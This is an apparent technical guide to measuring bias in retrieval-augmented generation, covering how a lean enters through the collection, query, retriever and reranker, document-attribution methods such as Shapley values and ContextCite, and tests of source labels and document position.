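When the retrieved documents lean to one side, the lean may come from the collection, the query, the retriever or the reranker. An evaluator can find the source by scoring the documents at each step from the collection to the prompt and noting where the score changes.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a news archive holds 10,000 articles, and a judge has labelled each as conservative (side 1), liberal (side 2) or neither. A user asks, "How much would a higher minimum wage help struggling families?" The retriever fetches 50 candidates and the reranker keeps five. Four are liberal and one is neither, so the retrieval skew is (0 − 4) ÷ 5 = −0.8. The evaluator then counts the articles at every earlier step.

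| Set of articles | Side 1 | Side 2 | Neither | Balance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive (10,000) | 3,600 | 4,400 | 2,000 | −0.08 | |
| Relevant to the minimum wage (200) | 60 | 100 | 40 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Fetched for neutral wordings (50, average) | 12 | 24 | 14 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| Fetched for the user's wording (50) | 10 | 30 | 10 | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| Top five before reranking | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.40 | 0 |
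| Top five after reranking | 0 | 4 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.40 |

The balance of the whole archive reflects what its builders put in. The next row shows how coverage of this topic differs from the rest of the archive. If neutrally worded queries return a different balance from that of the relevant articles, some feature of one side's documents makes the retriever more likely to return them. The difference between the results for the neutral wordings and for the user's own wording is the effect of the query, and the last two rows show the effect of the reranker.

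In this example the reranker seems to be the main cause, but five documents are too few to tell. Five articles drawn at random from the 50 candidates would lean at least as far as −0.8 about one time in five. The evaluator needs to repeat the count over many questions and average the changes.

The retriever under test can't be used to decide which articles are relevant, because the comparison would then miss its preferences. In their study of Twitter, Kulshrestha and colleagues counted every tweet containing the query's words as relevant. Embedders have no such cutoff, since they give every document a score. One solution is to pool the top results of several different retrievers and have a judge mark the relevant ones.

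Averages over all questions can hide opposite effects. Kulshrestha and colleagues found that tweets about each party's most popular presidential candidate leaned towards the opposing party. Twitter's ranking reduced that lean for the Democrat and increased it for the Republican.

### How the collection's lean reaches the answers

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) changed the collection and kept the rest of the system fixed. They gathered 64,142 sentences about gender, age, race and religion from nine datasets and treated each sentence as a document. Every stereotyped sentence, such as "women don't know how to drive", had a counterpart that reversed it. This gave them three collections: only stereotypes, only reversals, and both.

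The questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, and from its Chinese and Japanese versions. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The answer isn't in the text, so the right choice is "unknown". The researchers used the signed skew score, in percent, counting answers that follow the stereotype as side 1 and those that go against it as side 2.

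The table shows average scores on gender questions of this kind for the same five generators, each reading ten retrieved sentences. The English averages come from the results for the individual models.

| Language | No retrieval | Stereotypes only | Both | Reversals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Chinese | 9.0 | 31.8 | 11.4 | −8.3 |
| Japanese | 1.5 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

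In English, stereotyped documents raised the gender score of all 16 generators tested, and for ten of them the confidence intervals with and without retrieval did not overlap. The score of the largest instruction-tuned model, Qwen 72B, rose from −0.5 to 12.2, so a low score without documents did not prevent an increase. Age in Japanese was an exception, with a score that was already 24.6 without retrieval and was 23.8 with stereotyped documents. The documents had much less influence when the text of a question did contain the answer.

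Zhang and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of sentence. As the stereotyped share fell from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 24.0 to 20.7, 15.4, 11.5 and 10.2. This 14-point shift between the extremes is a low sensitivity, about 0.07. One reason may be the prompt, which included a warning that the documents might contain stereotypes and an instruction to focus on the question.

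Two of their results show why an evaluator should look at both the whole collection and the sentences retrieved from it. The collection did not cover nationality, and 68% of the sentences retrieved for nationality questions were about race, but GPT-3.5's score on those questions still rose from 17.8 to 24.1. Removing stereotypes about one group may therefore not be enough. The embedder Contriever retrieved 59% stereotyped sentences on gender questions from the evenly mixed collection, while a keyword retriever retrieved 46%.

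The comparison between languages is weaker than the comparison between collections because Zhang and colleagues translated the English sentences by machine. Of the translations they checked, 16% of the Japanese and 2% of the Chinese had lost a gender pronoun. The documents were also single, blunt sentences, and a long article with one stereotyped remark may have a smaller effect.

### What retrievers prefer apart from relevance

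A retriever can favour one political side even if it doesn't rank documents by their politics. If think tanks on one side publish short summaries and those on the other publish long reports, a retriever that ranks short texts higher will return a skewed set of documents.

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested six retrievers for four such preferences, using document pairs from a benchmark introduced in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025). Both documents in a pair contain the answer, but one is shorter, gives the answer earlier, repeats the query's exact words where the other paraphrases, or mentions the key names more often. With 200 pairs for each preference, the retrievers significantly favoured this document in 21 of 24 combinations of retriever and preference. The preference for shorter documents was the strongest.

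Many RAG systems have a language model rewrite the query before searching. Goyal and colleagues found that this reduced the average strength of the preferences by 54% and the number of significant ones from 21 to 13. They measured strength with the t-statistic, which divides the average difference in score within the pairs by its standard error. The t-statistic therefore falls if the preference shrinks or if the scores become noisier. For example, with 200 pairs, an average difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08, t is 8.8. Doubling the standard deviation halves t to 4.4 without changing the average preference.

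Noise seems to explain much of the improvement. After rewriting, the retrievers' scores depended more on where the answer appeared and on how often the query's words were repeated, and only slightly less on length.

A harder test combined these features in 250 pairs of documents. One document in each pair was short, repetitive and close to the query's wording but lacked the answer, while the other contained the answer among unrelated text. Guessing would pick the right document half the time. The three retrievers with reported results picked it 0%, 0.8% and 2.0% of the time. After rewriting, the rates were 0%, 0.8% and 3.6%. Searching with a made-up passage that might answer the query worked better, with up to 20% correct. The best result, 26%, came from a model that had first been trained on the source document, which is rarely practical. Goyal and colleagues did not test the effect on answers,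 and their retrievers are older than the embedders now in common use.

Newer embedders also favour answers that their underlying language model predicts more strongly, which bears more directly on skew. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) found this preference in all eight retrievers tested, including two recent Qwen3 embedders, by comparing sentences that were identical except for the answer they gave. The correlations between the strength of the language model's prediction and the retriever's preference ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. The preference also appeared on questions with several valid answers, so an embedder may favour passages about the best-known leader of a movement over equally relevant passages about others. The main tests used short template sentences, so the size of the effect on real articles is uncertain.

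Whether retrievers favour machine-written text depends on how they were trained. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, mixed human passages with machine-written versions of the same content and tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages people had marked as relevant favoured the machine-written versions on every dataset, though nine of these 70 results were not statistically significant. General-purpose embedders gave mixed results, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that keyword retrievers vary too.

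Training experiments support this explanation. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with marked passages. On scientific claims, its preference shifted from 19.9 in favour of human text to 25.5 in favour of machine text, on a scale from −200 to 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that the marked passages resemble machine-written ones, for example by being more predictable to a language model. But predictability alone explains little, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in either direction, and Xion and Nejdl found that a similar measure matched relevance about as often as chance.

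To test whether such a feature causes a skew, an evaluator can edit articles from both sides to the same length, put the main claim first in each, and run the neutral queries again. If the retrieved set now matches the balance of the relevant articles, the skew came from the articles' length or the position of their main claim.

### Rewording the query

Queries often reveal the asker's views. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, measured how this affects retrieval from a collection of about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on every story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, with both queries in a pair about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, the left-leaning query asks how a $10.10 minimum wage would benefit low-income workers, and the right-leaning one asks how it would harm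 jobs and small businesses.

All six retrievers returned more articles that matched the query's lean. The balance of the top ten differed by 0.023 to 0.045. Exchanging one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes that balance by 0.2, so the effect equals one exchange in every four to nine pairs of queries. This is much smaller than the invented wording effect in the minimum wage example. Real users also choose which aspect to ask about, which may widen the gap. Questions from Reddit showed the same tendency, although the liberal and conservative questions also differed in topic.

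When Tang, Deas and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each query's words were associated with one side, a significant difference remained for all six retrievers, so the effect did not come only from partisan vocabulary. Replacing loaded words in a query may therefore not remove its lean.

A query's wording can also lower the quality of the results. The same researchers rewrote 4,999 health questions with features of African American Language, and every retriever ranked the doctor's original reply lower. The artificial rewrites probably exaggerate the effect of dialect, but naturally written questions showed a gap in the same direction.

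An evaluator who goes on to generate answers should reword only the search query and give the model the original question each time, because the framing of a health question also changed the answer in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025). Search agents require a different test because they write new queries in response to what they have read.

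### Changing only a demographic term

Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a way that should not matter and checks that the output stays equivalent. To test a retriever, the tester can add a demographic term to the query. For example, "What is bad for the body but people keep doing it?" should retrieve equivalent documents whether or not the query describes the asker as elderly.

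In *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues (2026) added each of 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation and age to each of 100 short texts, which gave 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts. The system retrieved four online comments for each text, and a small language model then classified the text's sentiment. They counted a retrieval failure when the number of toxic comments among the four differed between the two texts in a pair, which happened in 29.1% of pairs. The rate ranged from 17% for "elderly" to 42% for "gay".

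The final classification changed in 18% to 33% of pairs, depending on the model. Oliveira and colleagues stress that the retriever had passed in 74% of these cases, but it passed in 71% of all pairs, so one would expect about 71% if retriever failures and classification changes were unrelated. Across the three models, the classification changed in 24% of cases when the retriever failed and in 28% when it passed. Only Mistral's classifications changed more often after a retriever failure. The study therefore gives little evidence that these failures caused the changes. The model also saw the demographic term in its prompt and could have reacted to it directly.

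The result depends on what counts as equivalent, because four harmless comments can replace four others without changing the toxicity count. In a second experiment, with 99 general questions and passages from Wikipedia, Oliveira and colleagues compared the documents themselves. For two sets of five passages, they divided the number of shared passages by the number of distinct passages across both sets. The average was 0.33, which falls between the scores for sharing two passages (0.25) and three (0.43). Race terms changed the documents most, with an average of 0.20, and age terms least, with 0.55.

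The system sometimes retrieved passages about the term added to a query instead of the query's topic. When the query "What's a total waste of money yet people still pay for?" included the word "Hispanic", the system retrieved passages about Hispanic identity, and the model used them in its answer. Reranking the passages by their links to related passages made almost no difference overall. Adding a term changed 64.5% of answers before reranking and 64.6% after.

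A changed set of documents shows only that the retriever is unstable. To find a skew, the evaluator has to score both sets and check whether the terms for one group consistently move the score in one direction. A control term such as "left-handed" would show how much adding any word changes the results.

### Before and after the reranker

A fair test of rerankers gives each one the same candidates, so that the retriever can't cause differences in what they select. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, gave three language models the same eight articles on each of 345 news stories, in the same shuffled order. GPT-5-mini picked articles that repeated each other more than a keyword ranker's picks did, while Llama 3.1 8B's picks were less repetitive than the keyword ranker's when it chose five articles. A reranker that favours similar articles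 could fill the context with one side's version of a story.

Accuracy scores do not reveal such differences. In a second test on standard search queries, 74% of GPT-5.4-mini's top three passages were relevant, compared with 69% of a conventional reranker's, but the two shared only about one passage of the three. Replacing one accurate reranker with another can therefore change the balance of the passages the generator reads.

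The order of the candidates can also affect the reranker's output. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) reports that language models used as rerankers favour passages near the start of their input, and that when they fail to name a passage, the original order tends to survive. A lean in the retriever's ranking can therefore persist after reranking and appear to come from the reranker. In the minimum wage example, the evaluator would shuffle the 50 candidates several times and rerank each version. If the final five still lean by −0.8 on average, the original order is not the cause. A reranker cannot restore a document that the retriever failed to fetch, so a fairer reranker helps only if the candidates include both sides.

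### When the index is private

Most of these comparisons require access to the collection and to the candidates that the system discarded. An outsider testing a commercial system that searches the web sees only the question, the answer and some links. They cannot count the documents in the whole index or in its relevant part, or compare the order before and after reranking. The links may omit pages that the model read but did not cite, and the system may have sent several queries that the user never sees.

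Kulshrestha and colleagues could not inspect Twitter's ranking system, but they could collect the tweets that went into it. An evaluator who cannot collect the pages in a private web index can build a substitute pool from other search engines or a saved crawl of the web. If the system's links lean further to one side than that pool does, the index may lack pages from the other side or the ranking may have placed them too low, but the evaluator cannot determine which from this comparison.

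An evaluator can still reword the query or change a demographic term and compare the links. Web results change from hour to hour and may depend on the user's location, so the evaluator also needs to repeat the original query several times to see how much the links vary on their own. These tests can show that the system reacts to wording, but without the operator's logs, the evaluator can't tell whether the retriever, the reranker or a hidden rewriting step is responsible.

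## Measuring how much each document moved the answer

To check whether the generator gives one side's documents more weight, an evaluator can ask the same question repeatedly with different subsets of the documents and record how the answer changes. This method, called context attribution, scores each document's effect on the answer to a particular prompt, whereas position weights fitted across many questions describe only an average.

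An evaluator can record the change in two ways. One is to have the generator write a new answer from each subset and have a judge score it. The other is to keep the original answer and calculate how likely the generator would be to write it from each subset. The second way avoids the randomness of new answers, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide. It also measures how well each subset supports that particular answer, not which way the answer leans.

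Suppose the context contains three documents on the minimum wage. A and B report that an increase eliminated jobs (side 1), and C reports that it raised incomes (side 2). For each subset of these documents, the evaluator collects many answers and calculates the signed skew score.

| Documents in the prompt | Lean of the answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A, B or both | 0.6 |
| C | −0.4 |
| C with A, B or both | 0.2 |

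With all three documents, the answers lean by 0.2 towards side 1. Attribution should show how much each document contributed to that.

### Removing one document at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes each document in turn. *Jevidence* (2026) defines a document's score as the probability of the original answer with every document present, minus its probability without that document. This takes one run with all the documents and one with each document removed, so five documents need six runs. To study bias, the evaluator measures the change in the answer's lean instead of the change in its probability.

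In the example, removing only A or only B leaves the lean at 0.2, so each scores zero. Removing C raises the lean to 0.6, so C scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The three scores add up to −0.4, which suggests that the documents pushed the answers towards side 2, but they actually moved them by 0.2 towards side 1. The method fails here because when either A or B is removed, the other keeps the lean the same.

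Duplicates like these are common in long reports, which often repeat a chart's figures in the text or the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) covered up such figures in questions that four models had answered correctly. 76–94% of the answers stayed correct when they covered only the location listed in the benchmark, but only 20–53% did when they covered every copy they found. For 41–56% of the answers, covering one location made no difference but covering all of them did. Each percentage comes from only 25 to 32 answers, and the researchers chose inputs that contained a copy, but the effect was large in every model, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol.

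### Fitting a linear surrogate

A second approach removes several documents at once, at random, and fits a simple formula to the results. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced it for language models in *ContextCite*, a method that can score whole documents but that they mainly applied to sentences. It has three steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
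2. For each subset, calculate the probability that the model would write the original answer, and convert it to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up one weight for each sentence present. These weights are the attribution scores.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero. It suits answers that depend on only a few sentences and reduces the number of runs needed. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 99 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 subsets, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out and the other methods they tried at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely.

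An ordinary linear fit to the lean across all eight subsets in the three-document example assigns 0.3 each to A and B and −0.4 to C. Its predictions are off by 0.15 for every subset because the formula assumes that B adds as much when A is present as when it is absent, but B adds nothing once A is there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected duplicated information to cause such errors. They suggest holding back a few subsets from the fit and checking whether the formula predicts their results.

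Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their reports and found that a block of text containing the answer received about a third of its usual score when the same fact appeared elsewhere. Its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single block normally would. An evaluator who looks only at the top few scores could therefore miss a point that appeared in several documents.

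The method can also miss the source of a conclusion. If an answer gives a person's birth year and then their age, the age follows from the previous sentence, so removing documents may barely change its probability. Similarly, a closing line such as "on balance, the increase does more harm than good" may not be attributed to any document because it follows from the paragraphs above it. An evaluator can avoid this by generating a new answer for each subset of documents and scoring it as a whole.

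### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to documents, it adds them to the prompt one by one, records how much each changes the result, and averages over every possible order. For k documents, the value of document i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! ÷ k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain document i. |S| is the number of documents in S, and v(S) is the lean of the answers from S. The first bracket is the share of all document orders in which exactly the documents in S come before i.

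Three documents can be added in six orders. In three of them, A comes before B and raises the lean by 0.6. In the other three, B is already there, so A changes nothing. A's value is the average change, 0.3, and B's is the same. C lowers the lean by 0.4 in every order, so its value is −0.4. The values add up to 0.2, the lean of the answers with all three documents.

Four rules define the Shapley value. This agreement follows from the first, which requires the documents' values to add up to the total change. The second gives equal values to documents with identical effects, and the third gives zero to a document that never changes the score. Under the fourth, if a score is the sum of two others, each document's value is the sum of its values for those two. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all four rules.

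The linear fit matched the Shapley values here, but it can understate a side's influence when more of its documents repeat the same point. If five documents made A's point instead of two, each would have a Shapley value of 0.12, for a total of 0.6. A linear fit to random subsets would give each about 0.04, for a total of 0.19, because a random half of the documents nearly always includes another document that makes the point.

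A and B can have equal values even if the model used only A, provided it would have used B if A had been missing. Removing documents cannot distinguish this case from one where the model used both equally.

The main disadvantage is the amount of computation, because k documents have 2ᵏ subsets and the generator must run several times on each. Five documents have 32 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Most practical methods therefore sample some of the subsets or avoid rerunning the generator.

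### Two shortcuts that avoid rerunning the generator

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) designed *MaxShapley* to help AI search companies pay publishers for their contributions to answers. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The method assumes that the value of a set of sources is the sum of the set's highest scores on each point, which makes the exact Shapley values easy to calculate. If two sources support a point at 0.9 and 0.6, the method splits the first 0.6 equally between them and gives the remaining 0.3 to the stronger one, so their values are 0.6 and 0.3.

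Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three datasets (100 from HotPotQA, 100 from MuSiQUE and 95 from MS MARCO), each with six candidate sources. They measured the overlap between the highest-scoring sources and those that two people had marked as relevant, dividing the number of sources in both sets by the number in either. On MuSiQUE, the overlap averaged 0.88, and MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that the full Shapley calculation needed. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar accuracy. MaxShapley's rankings agreed strongly with those of the full calculation on HotPotQA and MuSiQUE, and moderately on MS MARCO.

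MaxShapley is hard to use for diagnosing bias because it measures how well a source supports the answer, and the model may have written that answer without using the source. It also has no negative scores. In the minimum wage example, C would get no credit on a key point about job losses, although it pulled the answers 0.4 in the other direction.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by replacing the generator with a lookup table. For every word or word fragment in the context, the table stores a vector representing the text before it. To attribute a word in the answer, the method finds the places in the context where the preceding text is most similar to the text before that word, and checks whether the same word follows. For this kind of lookup, the number of steps needed to compute exact Shapley values grows at most with the square of the context's length,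 instead of doubling with every added word.

TokenShapley identified the right passage 91–93% of the time, depending on the model, on 1,319 examples from QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the source passage of key words. It was right 82–85% of the time on 197 examples from a similar dataset, Verifiability-Granular. It found every answer in a test of looking up random keys. Its combined score for precision and recall on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions was 0.417, almost the same as ContextCite's 0.412 with 256 subsets.

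Most of these tests measure whether the method finds the passage containing the answer. A test on news summaries came closer to measuring influence, by removing the top-scoring sentences and checking how much less likely the original summary became. On the two models tested, removing the sentences ContextCite chose with 64 subsets lowered the summary's log-probability by 1.38 and 1.48, compared with 1.01 and 1.33 for TokenShapley. TokenShapley is therefore more useful for tracing a name or a date than for tracing a slant, which an answer can express in words that appear in none of the documents.

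### What the retriever ranked highly and what the generator used

Attribution scores can also show whether the generator relies on the documents the retriever ranked highest. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, combining two retrievers with three generators of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They used 200 questions from PopQA, 100 from QAMPARI and 100 from a set of conversational searches, with ten retrieved documents per question.

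Shapley values for ten documents were estimated by running the model on about 100 subsets of them instead of all 1,024. The values were fitted 200 times, each time to a different sample of those runs, and the results were averaged. In a test with five documents, where the exact values could be calculated, averaging made the estimates more accurate without more model runs.

The retriever's top document was outside the generator's three most influential documents for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the dataset and the models. The generator's most influential document was outside the retriever's top three for 15.0% to 83.0% of questions. Both low figures come from QAMPARI and both high ones from PopQA. With ten documents, two unrelated rankings would give 70%, so in the worst combinations the retriever's order did not help predict which documents the generator would use.

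The generators also used documents in an almost all-or-nothing way. A few documents had high scores, and the rest clustered at a low level. When a context has three documents from one side and two from the other, the answer may therefore depend on a single document, and counting documents would not reveal this.

The generator may be right to ignore an irrelevant document that the retriever ranked first, so a mismatch between the rankings is not in itself a bias. On PopQA and QAMPARI, however, answers that contained a correct label came more often from runs with high agreement between the two rankings than from runs with low agreement. To look for bias, an evaluator would label which side each document takes and check whether the highly ranked documents that the generator ignored came mostly from one side. Randl and colleagues did not test this. Their documents also averaged only 50 to 90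 words, so the rates may differ for full articles.

### Comparing the influence of the two sides

Most attribution methods score whether an answer is correct, or how likely the model is to repeat its original answer. Neither score suits a disputed question, where documents on both sides can be accurate. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that the score can be any number computed from the output, such as sentiment. The signed skew score is another such number.

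The choice of score matters because some scores measure how much a document influenced the answer but not in which direction. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) has the model answer several times from each document alone and from all the documents, then compares how much the answers vary in meaning. In 86% of 3,000 wrong answers caused by a planted false document, that document had the highest score. The paper also suggests using the score to find bias. But if document A alone always produces an answer about job losses and document C alone always produces one about incomes, the two sets of answers are equally consistent, so A and C get the same score.

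To compare the two sides using Shapley values for the lean, the evaluator can reverse the sign for side 2 documents, so that each value measures a document's pull towards its own side. In the example, side 1's documents have an average pull of 0.3 and side 2's document has a pull of 0.4, so the generator seems to favour side 2.

That conclusion is wrong if A and B are copies of one press release. Treated as a single document, they have a pull of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for C, so the generator seems to favour side 1. The evaluator should group documents that make the same point before calculating the values, and report the results with and without grouping.

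Another possible error is that adding any document can shift the answer, whatever the document says. This shift was about 0.77 for Llama 405B in Kim and colleagues' political test. If a shift of that size also occurred with five documents, Shapley values would spread it among them, adding about 0.15 to each. Side 1's documents would then appear 0.15 stronger and side 2's 0.15 weaker, a difference of 0.3 unrelated to how the model weighs them. Starting with a neutral document on the topic already in the prompt, instead of an empty prompt, should remove most of this error.

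A single question cannot show a systematic preference, since one side's document may be clearer or contain better evidence. The evaluator therefore needs many questions and matched documents. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* explains why a preference might appear. An answer has to condense many retrieved facts into a few, and the rule the model uses to pick them determines which side's framing ends up in the answer.

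If matched documents move the answer equally but it still favors one side, the evaluator should check how many documents each side has and the model's own lean. If matched documents move the answer by different amounts, the cause is the weighting of the documents or the wording the generator uses for each side. This test can't distinguish between those two causes because it changes only the documents and measures only the finished answer.

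### Random variation and unusual prompts

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so part of every attribution score is due to chance. Suppose each answer in the example takes one side and the evaluator collects 20 answers per subset. C's leave-one-out score is then −0.4 with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.55, so the interval includes zero. C's Shapley value averages several comparisons, which narrows the margin to about ±0.30, but computing it takes 160 answers instead of the 80 needed for leave-one-out. With 100 answers per subset, the leave-one-out margin would be about ±0.25.

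This variation can also break the rules that make Shapley values attractive. For example, two identical documents may get different values because the model happened to answer differently. *llmSHAP* can store and reuse the result for each subset, which keeps the calculation consistent but does not make a noisy result more accurate.

Sampling the subsets adds another source of variation. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), different random seeds can produce different scores even when the model and its input stay the same. Yuan and colleagues tested ContextCite and found that the rankings of text blocks were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 subsets, so they reported only averages. An evaluator can repeat the whole procedure with several seeds and ignore differences between documents that do not persist across seeds.

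The judge's scores can also depend on how an answer is worded. Patel and colleagues found that a language model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that human readers took to mean the same thing. Repeating the judgement did not help, because the model gave the same text nearly the same score each time. Asking a narrower question, such as which side an answer supports, may reduce the problem.

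Removing text can also create prompts that rarely occur in use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting a sentence about one man, so that "he" in the next sentence refers to another. Removing whole documents mostly avoids this, but a generator that normally receives five documents may refuse to answer, or answer from what it learned in training, when it receives only one. Prompts with few documents count heavily in a Shapley value. With three documents, a third of each document's value comes from comparing a prompt that contains no documents with one that contains only that document.

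An evaluator can replace each removed document with a neutral one of similar length, so that the prompt always contains the same number of documents. The score then measures the removed document's effect compared with the neutral text, which is usually what the evaluator wants to know.

### When a document seems to have no effect

A score near zero can mean that the model did not use the document, that another document contained the same information, or that the model had learned the information in training and could supply it without the document.

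Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether attribution scores can identify answers that come from memory. They changed a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the false value had used the passages, while one that gave the original value had relied on memory. They then scored how well various methods distinguished the two kinds of answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on the only model it was tested on.

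Removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once and does not force the model to choose between them. If the model can get the same value from memory or another passage, its answer hardly changes, whichever source it originally used.

Asking the model without documents does not show where its answer came from either, because a model that can state a fact without documents can still take its answer from them. Qwen2.5 7B could state the original value without any passages in 220 cases, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

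Changing what a document says is more informative than removing it. In the minimum wage example, the evaluator could edit C to report falling incomes, leave everything else the same, and check whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the model was using C, even if removing C had made little difference. The edit has to cover the title as well as the text. When Abbas and colleagues initially left titles unchanged, some models could still read the original value there, and the measured reliance on memory was roughly twice as high.

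The new claim also has to be plausible. Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false dates were 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when they were 120 to 200 years off. Larger models may also detect the change. About a quarter of Qwen2.5 14B's answers included the altered value, the value from memory and a warning that the source seemed wrong. The judge needs a separate category for such answers, because the model read the document but did not adopt its claim.

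## Testing whether a source's name or a document's position earns it weight

An attribution score measures how much a document influenced an answer, but not why. A report on job losses may have more influence because it has better data, because a well-known newspaper published it, or because it came first in the prompt. An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by keeping the text the same and changing only the stated source or the position.

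### Swapping labels and rotating documents

In a label-swap test, the evaluator asks the same question twice about the same documents, swapping their source labels the second time. If only the text matters, the answers should not change. A third run with the labels hidden shows how the system answers from the text alone.

The order test puts each document in each position once. With five documents, this takes only five of the 120 possible orders: ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. This cyclic rotation balances positions but not neighbours, since B comes directly after A in four of the five runs. Starting from a different random order for each question reduces that problem.

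The two tests can share the same runs. Suppose document X reports that a minimum wage increase eliminated jobs (side 1) and document Y reports that it raised incomes (side 2). The evaluator attributes them to newspapers P and Q both ways, presents them in both orders, and measures how far the answers lean toward either side.

| Stated sources | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|
| X from P, Y from Q | 0.2 | 0 |
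| X from Q, Y from P | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Swapping the names moves the average from 0.1 to −0.3, a change of 0.4. Swapping the positions moves it from 0 to −0.2, a change of 0.2. The average of all four combinations, −0.1, reflects the texts and the model's own lean. An evaluator who ran only the first combination would have measured 0.2 and concluded that the system favours side 1.

The swap has to replace every trace of the source, including the URL and any mention of the publisher in the article. Some swaps create mismatches, such as a left-wing editorial under a right-wing masthead, and the mismatch itself may affect the model's answer.

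Asking the model which source it trusts is quicker but unreliable. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on 15 pairs of source types. In 38 of the 195 cases, when the two sources contradicted each other, the model did not favour the one it rated as more credible.

### How much position matters

Researchers first studied position effects among people using search engines. In 2024, Nelson Liu and colleagues found a related effect in language models, which they called "lost in the middle". Models used a document less well when it was in the middle of a long prompt than near the beginning or end. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points.

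Document position now affects accuracy much less. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the one document with the answer at five positions among 20 documents, using 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. A gap of 2 points on 500 questions could be partly chance. Gaps were often larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4. Letting a model reason at length before answering made its accuracy more even across positions. However, the other 19 documents were picked at random from the same dataset, so they were easier to dismiss than the near misses a real retriever returns.

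Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested how the order of passages affects accuracy. Moving one relevant passage among four weak distractors changed accuracy by up to 5 points. But when they used five passages returned by a retriever, none of their ordering strategies did significantly better than shuffling. They attribute this to good retrievers ranking misleading passages highly along with relevant ones. With the better retrievers, over 60% of queries had at least one highly misleading passage in the top ten. Moving the top-ranked passages to a favoured position therefore gives both relevant and misleading passages more influence.

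These results are reassuring about accuracy but provide little evidence about skew. On a disputed question, order can move the answer from one side to the other without making it wrong. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one correct document and one that contradicted it. Reversing the two documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct document first and 71.4% with it second. For Qwen3.5 9B, accuracy differed by only 2 points, although at least 11.4% of its answers changed, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out. An evaluator should therefore report the share of answers that change as well as average accuracy.

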